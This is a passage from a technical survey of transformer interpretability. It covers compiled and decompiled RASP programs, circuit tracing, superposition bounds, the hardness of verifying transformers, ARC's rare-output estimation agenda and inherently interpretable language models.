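The theory contributed to this result. The associative algorithm comes from proofs about what shallow transformers can do, and the layer count alone rules out the sequential algorithm beyond the first 13 of the 100 rearrangements. But Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so a search limited to published constructions would have missed what many of the models do. For three objects, the theory also allows a parallel algorithm that none of the models seem to have learned. Li and colleagues stress that matching the predicted pattern is necessary but not sufficient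 to show that a model uses an algorithm. It is still unclear how the parity-associative models combine the part of the answer that parity leaves open, and this step may rely on memorized cases. The experiments also don't settle whether language models use either algorithm when they read a story.

### Compiling a known program into weights

Interpretability tools are hard to check because nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, got around this by building networks whose algorithm they had chosen themselves. Tracr is a compiler. It takes a program in RASP, the language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, and produces weights that run it. This program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x":

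```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. It lists every value that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are.
3. It turns each operation on single entries into a feed-forward block, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head.
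4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that every result is ready before another block needs it.
5. It gives each variable its own places in the network's vectors, which no other variable may use.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has vectors of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x`, and one holds the answer. One feed-forward block and one attention head perform the whole computation. Since we know this in advance, we can check whether a tool meant to find the important parts of a network finds these.

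Other researchers have turned the idea into benchmarks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one set of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs that come with their compiled networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) discusses tools that locate circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. It calls networks whose circuits are known by construction the clearest established source of right answers for checking these tools.

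Compiled networks can also test whether a tool can distinguish networks that behave the same but work differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" directly followed by a "b". One has a single rule for the pair, while the other checks separately whether the previous token is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the answers. The compiled networks agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters, so a tool must examine their internals to tell them apart on these strings.

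A tool that passes such tests may still fail on a trained network. Compiled networks use only hard attention and no layer normalization, and they often have more layers than they need. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* reduces the gap by converting compiled networks into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists several other ways in which newer designs depart from Tracr's assumptions, including how a network marks positions, how it rescales its vectors, and whether its feed-forward blocks add constants.

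### Training networks that are already programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, went in the other direction and trained networks that convert directly into Python code. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two restrictions they imposed on these networks. Each variable has its own part of the vector, as in Tracr, and each attention head must follow a discrete matching rule. A head may mix several options during training, but the procedure gradually forces it to settle on one.

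In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 such networks on nine small tasks and found that mistakes are easier to trace in code that people can read. The table shows the percentages of correct tokens and completely correct answers for the best networks, then the percentage of completely correct answers after the researchers changed the training.

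| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Count how many values occur equally often | 98.4 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | 75.1 | 2.7 | 76.3 |
| The same, with a letter marking each digit | 91.5 | 39.7 | 84.2 |
| Rank values by how often they occur | 82.9 | 16.5 | 57.6 |

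The changes included more training data and larger networks, and the test set for ranking changed too, so the last column doesn't show the effect of any single change.

Even the network with a perfect score on counting made a mistake. A program that searches for counterexamples found that, given seven copies of the number 4, the network answered 6 instead of 7. The extracted code showed that the network had counted seven correctly but couldn't output 7, because 7 was never an answer in its training examples. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values.

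Ranking went less well. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the network gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a step that correctly counted four 4s and then lowered the score of the answer 3 far more than the score of the answer 4. They could explain single errors but didn't recover the ranking algorithm. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components.

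Forcing a network to make discrete choices also reduces accuracy. At one point in training, an addition network that still mixed its options got 90.5% of sums right, but the code extracted from it got 14.2% right.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, restricted their networks further to get shorter programs. Every variable is a single number, each attention head copies one earlier number, and each small feed-forward block combines two. After training, they tested whether each head always copied from a fixed distance back or copied the largest or smallest number nearby, and they searched for a formula that fit each block. From a network that had learned to tell whether the last two bits differ, they extracted a formula that simplifies to *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which gives the correct answer for every pair of bits.

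The extracted programs solved 20 of 24 whole-number tasks perfectly. They scored 98% on balanced brackets but only 2% on one physics task. Because each head fetches a single number, tasks that draw on many positions may need more layers as the input grows, so the design loses some of a transformer's power.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Nobody trains commercial models under such restrictions. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) therefore started from ordinary small GPT-2-style transformers, with one to four layers and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. They trained each one on a single task, with inputs of up to 50 tokens.

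The method first rewrites the network as an equivalent program. After the first layer, the vector at each position is a sum of contributions from the token, the position, each attention head, and the feed-forward block. The program gives each contribution its own variable. Unlike RASP itself, it keeps softmax attention, so it can match the network closely. A network with one layer and four heads becomes 56 lines of code. With four layers, the program grows to 16,201,616 lines because every later head can use all the variables before it.

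Huang and colleagues then delete lines. They train a switch for each part of the program, rewarding it for using few parts and for keeping its predictions close to the network's. Both of the networks above had learned to find the most frequent token in a string, and both programs shrank to the same three lines. In plain notation:

```
shares     = average of the tokens at all positions so far
scores     = shares
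prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Copying a string in which no token repeats takes two attention steps. The first records, at each position, the token before it. The second finds the position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 14, the second step finds the position after 14 and copies 23. Theorists had expected this method.

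To measure faithfulness, Huang and colleagues counted how often the program and the network gave the same answer at every position that matters, on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They called a decompilation successful if the two agreed on at least 90% of inputs. Agreement averaged 95% among the successful decompilations.

| Tasks | Networks that stayed accurate on longer inputs | How many of those they decompiled | Other networks they decompiled |
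|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and parity | 8 | 8 | 0 of 3 |
| 17 simple formal languages | 14 | 9 | 0 of 3 |

This is the most direct support so far for the C-RASP hypothesis about length generalization, because it shows that ordinary training often finds short programs, at least in small networks.

The method failed on five languages, all for the same reason. It has to replace layer normalization with a simpler linear step, and the networks trained on these languages depended on the full version. One of the five is the light switch, for which C-RASP has no program. Its network did well on longer random strings, but Huang and colleagues didn't build a harder test for it.

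Erratic behaviour on long inputs explains only some of the failures. Six networks were nearly perfect at the training length but broke down beyond it. When Huang and colleagues required the program to match only the inputs on which the network was reliable, they could decompile three of the six. They still found no program for the other three, so a network can be right on almost all of these inputs and still compute its answers in a way that this method can't reduce to a program.

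The programs also vary in how readable they are. Only about a third of the attention rules in the final programs match a named operation such as "same token". For the rest, a person has to study a table of numbers and guess the rule. In the sorting network, for example, the table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. The program can also differ between training runs on the same task. Ten networks that had learned to find the most frequent token all gave the same program, whereas seven that copied strings without repeated pairs gave four different ones.

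### Methods that start from the network

Other researchers make no assumption about which algorithms a transformer can run. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method from Anthropic that replaces the feed-forward parts of a language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then graphs the steps from one prompt to the model's answer. The researchers used it to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model, and Anthropic later released it for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents the software, which its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. That is more than 4,000 times the size of the largest network that Huang and colleagues decompiled, which has about 3 million.

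The two methods also recover different things. A graph explains one prompt, and Anthropic says it shows the model's steps only partially. Huang and colleagues point out that when a network copies a string, the token it needs may be anywhere in the text, so a graph has to include a link to every position. A program covers every position with one line, however long the text is.

Researchers can also train a network to have small circuits from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports language models in which training forces most weights to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting only a circuit badly hurt performance on its task, so the model needed it. The researchers also trained linear maps, called bridges, that translate between a sparse model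 and an existing ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the nonzero weights in such models one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) generated programs for large models without using the theory. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of each attention head's weights and asked it for Python code that predicts those weights from the text alone. For GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they picked the best program for each head from the whole collection. To score a program, they took the smaller of its weight and the head's weight on each token, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger weights. If a head's weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1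 and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the score is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The average score was 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

They also tested the programs inside the models. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16% on average, which is an increase of about 0.15 in the loss. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because on question-answering tests, deleting the same heads did about as well until roughly half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. The programs also describe only where a head attends, and the network still computes what the head does with the information.

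| Work | Networks | What it recovered | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Restricted, mostly 1 to 4 layers | Code for the whole network; 3 of 9 programs had no errors on short inputs | Running every short input, or a search for counterexamples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Restricted, small | Short programs, fully right on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Right answers on a test set |
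| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary, about 3 million parameters or fewer | Short programs for 17 of 28 tasks | Agreement with the network on at least 90% of inputs |
| Hayes and colleagues | Ordinary, up to 3 billion | Where heads look, with an average overlap of 69% to 79% | Replacing heads and measuring the damage |
| *Weight-sparse transformers* | Trained with mostly zero weights | Small circuits for simple tasks | Deleting the circuit |
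| *Circuit-Tracer* | Ordinary, up to 14 billion | A graph of the steps for one prompt | Changing parts of the graph and watching the output |

### What the formal models leave out

Most of the proofs simplify attention, precision or both, which limits how directly they help. Some earlier translations from transformers to logic produce one formula for each number in the network's vectors. A model with vectors of 4,096 numbers would need thousands of formulas per layer, and most of those numbers have no meaning by themselves. Such a translation proves what the network can compute but doesn't help a reader understand it. Huang and colleagues got short programs by giving variables to tokens and positions instead of individual numbers, and then deleting nearly everything.

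Their programs also match C-RASP exactly only if they round their results to a fixed number of bits, restrict attention scores to particular values, and use no position numbers. Their method applies to networks that add a position vector to each token, as GPT-2 does, but most current models mark positions differently. Further engineering may remove this limit. Li and colleagues' approach applies more widely, because probes and patching work on any transformer and need the theory only to suggest what to look for.

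The size of the tasks is a more serious obstacle. A network with 3 million weights reduces to three lines because its training data contained only one task. A language model learns grammar, facts and thousands of skills from the same data, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe everything it learns. They consider it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, but they haven't tested this.

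There is one good piece of evidence that trained networks learn the methods the theory describes. The two-step method for copying is the same as the induction head, an attention pattern that interpretability researchers found in 2022 by studying real language models directly. They didn't need the theory to find it, but the theory explains why it works at any length and why large models made mistakes at repeated tokens when they copied Latin-like paragraphs.

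## Whether a complete description would be small enough to use

Huang and colleagues extracted their short programs from small networks that had each learned a single task. For transformers in general, the theory shows that an exact description exists but gives reasons to expect it to be enormous.

For a transformer with fixed precision and no position vectors, the description can be a finite automaton. This would be very useful because standard algorithms can check whether two automata accept the same strings, or whether an automaton accepts any string at all. If the accepted strings were the inputs on which a model reveals a password, an automaton that accepts nothing would guarantee that the model never reveals it. A working group in Barcelo and colleagues' seminar report considered this use but saw a problem with the automaton's size. The known conversions take several steps, and the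 number of states grows faster than exponentially with the precision and the number of layers.

### Why the automaton gets so large

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that some of this growth is unavoidable for transformers in which each head draws only on its single best match.

Take a network that accepts only the list of all four-bit numbers in order: 0000#0001#0010# and so on up to 1111#. At each #, an attention head finds the previous #, and the feed-forward part checks that the number has gone up by one. Each extra bit adds only a few operations to the network but more than doubles the length of the accepted string, which has 80 tokens for four-bit numbers and 22 million for twenty-bit numbers.

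An automaton that accepts the same strings needs at least as many states as the shortest of those strings has tokens. If it passed through the same state twice while reading that string, we could cut out the tokens in between, and it would accept a shorter one. For twenty bits, it needs at least 22 million states.

The proof then uses such lists as the rows of a table, with an extra symbol in each cell. A second head finds the most recent cell with the same number, which is the cell directly above, so the network can check each row against the one before. The symbols in a row of 2ᴺ cells can form a binary counter, which takes 2 to the power 2ᴺ rows to finish, or about 10³⁰⁸ rows for *N* = 10. The size of the network grows only polynomially with *N*, but the automaton needs at least one state per row.

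Other kinds of description are shorter but can still be very long. Formulas in linear temporal logic, which use phrases such as "at some earlier position", may have to be exponentially longer than the network's description, but never more than exponentially longer. A recurrent network with fixed precision may also need to be exponentially larger, because it needs 2ᴺ bits of memory to distinguish that many rows. That is 1,024 bits for *N* = 10 and about a billion for *N* = 30.

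C-RASP, the counting language, has the same problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) translates fixed-precision transformers into C-RASP, and one step can lengthen the program by about *p*²*d*² × 2^(*p*²*d*), where *d* is the length of the vectors and *p* is the number of bits per number. For a tiny network with vectors of 16 numbers and 4 bits per number, that is about 5 × 10⁸⁰. This figure is for one general method, and a particular network may have a much shorter program, as the decompiled networks did.

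### Checking a property on every input

Large counters also make it hard to check a network directly, without converting it first. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that, for their transformers, even deciding whether any input makes the network answer "yes" is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory exponential in the size of the problem. It is equally hard to check whether two transformers answer "yes" to the same strings. Testing can't replace these checks, because a fairly small network can answer "no" to every string shorter than 10³⁰⁸ tokens and "yes" to a longer one.

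No algorithm can answer the first question for every network with unlimited precision. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes a proof of this for networks that average equally over tied best matches and have no position information. Such a network can test whether the counts of different tokens satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, it can accept a string with *x* copies of *a* and *y* copies of *b* if *x*² = 2*y*² + 1, as with three *a*s and two *b*s. An end marker lets it turn shares into counts, as in the letter-counting example. The network therefore accepts some string exactly if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

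These results are about the hardest networks of a given kind, which theorists build on purpose. Nobody has shown that training produces transformers with huge counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact softmax transformers can be. They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't hold such counters and would be easier to check. Practical tools for checking networks without attention have improved a great deal over the past decade, even though the worst cases for those networks are hard too.

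### More features than dimensions

An automaton describes which strings a network accepts. Interpretability researchers usually want a description in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Many of the numbers in a network's vectors respond to several unrelated features rather than just one. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by overlapping their representations.

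*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a network that stores two features in a single number. The network adds 1 if the first feature is present and subtracts 1 if the second is. It then treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second.

| French | Dog | Stored number | What the network reads back |
|---|---|---|---|
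| no | no | 0 | neither |
| yes | no | 1 | French |
| no | yes | −1 | dog |
| yes | yes | 0 | neither (wrong) |

If two features are each present in 1% of texts, independently, both are present in only one text in 10,000. The network can then recover 99% of each feature's variance from one number. This requires a nonlinear step that discards values with the wrong sign for that feature. The best linear formula recovers only half of the variance, however rare the features are.

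Three features fit into two dimensions as three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If one feature is present with strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½. Replacing the negative readings with zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel out, and the readings are the same as if none were present.

The number of dimensions needed to represent many features depends on how many are present at once and how the network reads them. Suppose 100 out of a million features are present at a time. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect imply that a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of a vector needs about 900 dimensions, while a single matrix that has to work for every combination of features needs at least 20,000. A linear probe can therefore fail to find a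 feature that the vector contains.

Nobody knows how many features a large model has. Anthropic's researchers extracted about 12 million from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and thought it quite likely that the full number was orders of magnitude larger.

### Computing with overlapping features

Storing features is easier than using them to compute new ones. Suppose a layer has to detect, for many pairs of features, whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, so covering every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

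*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a way for many pairs of features to share neurons. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features, adds up how many of them are present, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero, so its output is positive only if at least two of its features are present. To check whether *A* and *B* are both present, we average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. Say there are four, each with one further feature: *ABC*, *ABD*, *ABE* and *ABF*. If only *A* and *B* are present, all four output 1, and the average is 1. If only *A* and *C* are present, the first neuron outputs 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25 instead of 0. We can make this error as small as we like by using more neurons, provided few features are present at once.

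If the *m* input features are themselves in superposition, about √*m* neurons are enough for all pairs, up to logarithmic factors, according to one of the theorems (the paper's abstract gives a weaker figure, *m* to the power ⅔). But those factors are large. Even when the inputs don't overlap, the proof uses about (log *m*)⁸ neurons. For 1,000 features that is around 5 million, ten times as many as you would need with one neuron per pair. The method saves neurons only when there are far more features. Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide enough networks with random weights already contain this kind of solution, so training might find it easily.

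*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds, using a counting argument. Suppose a network must compute 100,000 chosen pairs of 1,000 features, in a given order. There are hundreds of thousands of possible pairs for each output, so specifying one takes about 18.8 bits, and there are about 2 to the power 1.88 million different tasks. Each task needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least 1.88 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 235,000 weights, and if they form one square matrix, the layer has at least 485 neurons.

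In general, computing *m*′ features takes at least about √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons, and Adler and Shavit's construction uses about √*m*′ × log *m*′. These bounds don't contradict the result for all pairs, because that task is always the same and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The choice of pair comes later, at readout.

The lower bound implies that a layer with *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* features, although it can store exponentially many. For 4,096 neurons, the limit is about 1.4 million, ignoring constant factors. The number of features a network computes can therefore be close to its number of weights. If trained networks use most of this capacity, a complete list of their features and connections would be about as long as the list of weights, though its entries would be interpretable.

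### Finding the part that matters

A smaller goal is to find the circuit for one behaviour. Testing every subset of the network's components would find the smallest circuit that works, but a network with 100 attention heads has about 10³⁰ subsets of heads.

In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether better search methods exist for feed-forward networks without attention. They proved that many versions of the search problem are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is good enough. More modest questions were tractable. Practical tools look for an approximate circuit instead of the smallest one. For example, the computation required by the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows with roughly the square of the number of places in the network that it compares. That makes it fast enough for large models,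 but the hardness results apply to any method guaranteed to find the best circuit every time.

Networks may also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face, where 5 + 9 is 2 if the clock has 12 hours. They found two algorithms, both of which place each number at its position on a circle.

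The first, which researchers already knew, adds the angles of the two numbers. It uses the formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, so the network must multiply values from different tokens.

The second algorithm needs only an average. The midpoint between 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and twice 1 is also 2. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint towards 1 or 7, which are opposite each other, so the network only has to recognize the line through the centre that joins them. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre itself. A network can get around this with several circles that arrange the numbers differently, but it is less confident about pairs that are nearly opposite.

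Small changes to the design or the starting weights determined which of two algorithms a network learned, and some networks ran several copies of an algorithm side by side. A transformer can express both algorithms, so we can't tell from a theory of expressive power which one a given network uses.

Researchers studying the same behaviour in the same network can find different circuits, depending on whether they treat, for example, whole attention heads or single neurons as the smallest parts. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this dependence on the analysis perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

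### Settling for part of the description

The hardness results assume that a description of the whole network must be right on every input of every length, but people rarely need one that exact.

The seminar's working group discussed shrinking a network before describing it, for example by storing its weights in fewer bits or removing neurons and attention heads. If a network always outputs at least 0.9 for "yes" and at most 0.1 for "no", with 0.5 as the dividing line, then a simpler network whose outputs are always within 0.3 of the original's gives the same answers. Removing layers is usually harder, since it changes the computation much more.

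Another option is to explain the network's behavior on one prompt at a time, as circuit tracing does. These local explanations are much smaller, but researchers usually check them on prompts that closely resemble the original, often built from the same template. They don't show what the network will do with a very different prompt, which is often what people worry about.

Approximate descriptions are also hard to evaluate. Many researchers extract features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's vectors from a few active features at a time. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose feature directions stayed close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

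Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength. The weakest claim is that a vector contains some information about a feature. The strongest is that an explanation predicts what the network will do in situations that were not used to fit it.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Victoria Li and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers on the same artificial classification task. The models behaved alike on familiar inputs but followed several different rules on new kinds of input. Attention patterns on the familiar inputs helped predict which rule a model would follow. Models with hierarchical patterns were likely to apply a hierarchical rule to the new inputs.

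Surprisingly, this held even where removing the hierarchical patterns didn't stop the model from applying the rule. A sign can thus be useful for prediction without being part of the mechanism. But finding this one required many models trained on the same task, and nobody can train hundreds of versions of a frontier model.

### Predicting without reading

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, aims for an explanation of a network that a program can use, even if the explanation makes no sense to people and is as long as the network itself.

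The motivation is to estimate how often a model produces rare, catastrophic outputs. Suppose a separate system can recognize these outputs. If the rate is one in 10¹⁸, random testing will almost certainly never find one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a case where understanding the model helps. An output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. If each holds one time in a million, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate all three rates, and multiplying them gives the overall rate of 10⁻¹⁸.

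ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For every architecture there should be an estimation program, and for every setting of the weights an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that the program

- takes no longer than running the network on some number *S* of random inputs,
- has an average squared error no greater than the variance of the network's output divided by *S*, which is what random sampling achieves, and
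- works from the structure of the network and doesn't generalize from samples.

For instance, if the network answers "yes" half the time, the variance is 0.25. With *S* = 10,000, the squared error may be at most 0.000025, so the estimate will typically be within half a percentage point.

ARC has no formal definition of the third condition but illustrates it with an example. Suppose the program runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time, while a rough calculation from the network's structure suggests an average output of 0. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but ARC's program should answer 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation gives a structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

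An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the program to estimate the average well for random contexts. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list all the answers.

The argument for the principle is that a large enough pattern must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a network with 100 input bits will answer "yes" 50% of the time, but it does so 49% of the time. We can detect the difference with 10,000 samples. Perhaps several parts of the network use the same inputs, which makes their results correlated, and an explanation can include this. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the 49% is a coincidence. Checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits then takes fewer runs than sampling. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do far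 better on trained ones, because they have much more structure to exploit.

The results in the 2025 post are mostly about random objects:

| Problem | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chance that a random point satisfies many random linear conditions at once | Solved, in theory and in tests |
| Average output of a feed-forward network with random weights | Matches sampling in tests; sketch of a proof |
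| Average output of a two-layer network whose second layer is trained | Substantial but partial progress |

For random networks, the method works forward through the layers and estimates the mean of each neuron's output, the correlations between pairs of neurons, and, if time allows, correlations among larger groups. It breaks down for trained networks, because their important correlations may be among large groups.

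Transformers weren't on the list, and even the trained case had a very wide first layer with random weights. Someone also has to be able to find the explanation. ARC conjectures that a program could build the explanation during training for about the same cost as the training. Developers would pay about twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Building readable models

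Developers could also train models to be readable from the start, as with the restricted networks that convert into code. The usual objection is that such models are weaker and will fall further behind with scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues tested this at the company Guide Labs and published the results in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026).

They first used a program to label more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts from a list of over 33,000. Their models have an extra module between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final vector into a part for each known concept, a part for concepts without labels, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is a dot product with this vector, so the score splits in the same way. If "baguette" gets a score of 6, for example, 3 might come from French food, 2 from bakeries and 1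 from everything else. Removing the concept of French food would then lower the score to 3.

Madsen and colleagues trained both ordinary language models and diffusion models, with and without the module, across a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the module has a small, fixed effect on the scaling exponents, so the penalty doesn't grow with scale. Larger models also did better on their measures of readability. For instance, they predicted the concepts in a text more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

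Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, 4% of them in the module. It was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens and scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't isolate how readability affects performance, since the models also differ in data and design. The runs with and without the module are better evidence, but the formula fitted to them gave predictions of Steerling-8B's loss that were off by up to 0.11. That is several times the 0.03 gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, though the two kinds of loss aren't directly comparable.

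The module also explains only the last step. It shows which concepts raised a word's score, but nobody has described how the transformer layers below it, which hold nearly all of the parameters, compute those concepts. 33,000 labels are also few compared with the 12 million features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, so much of what a model represents may end up in the unlabeled parts.
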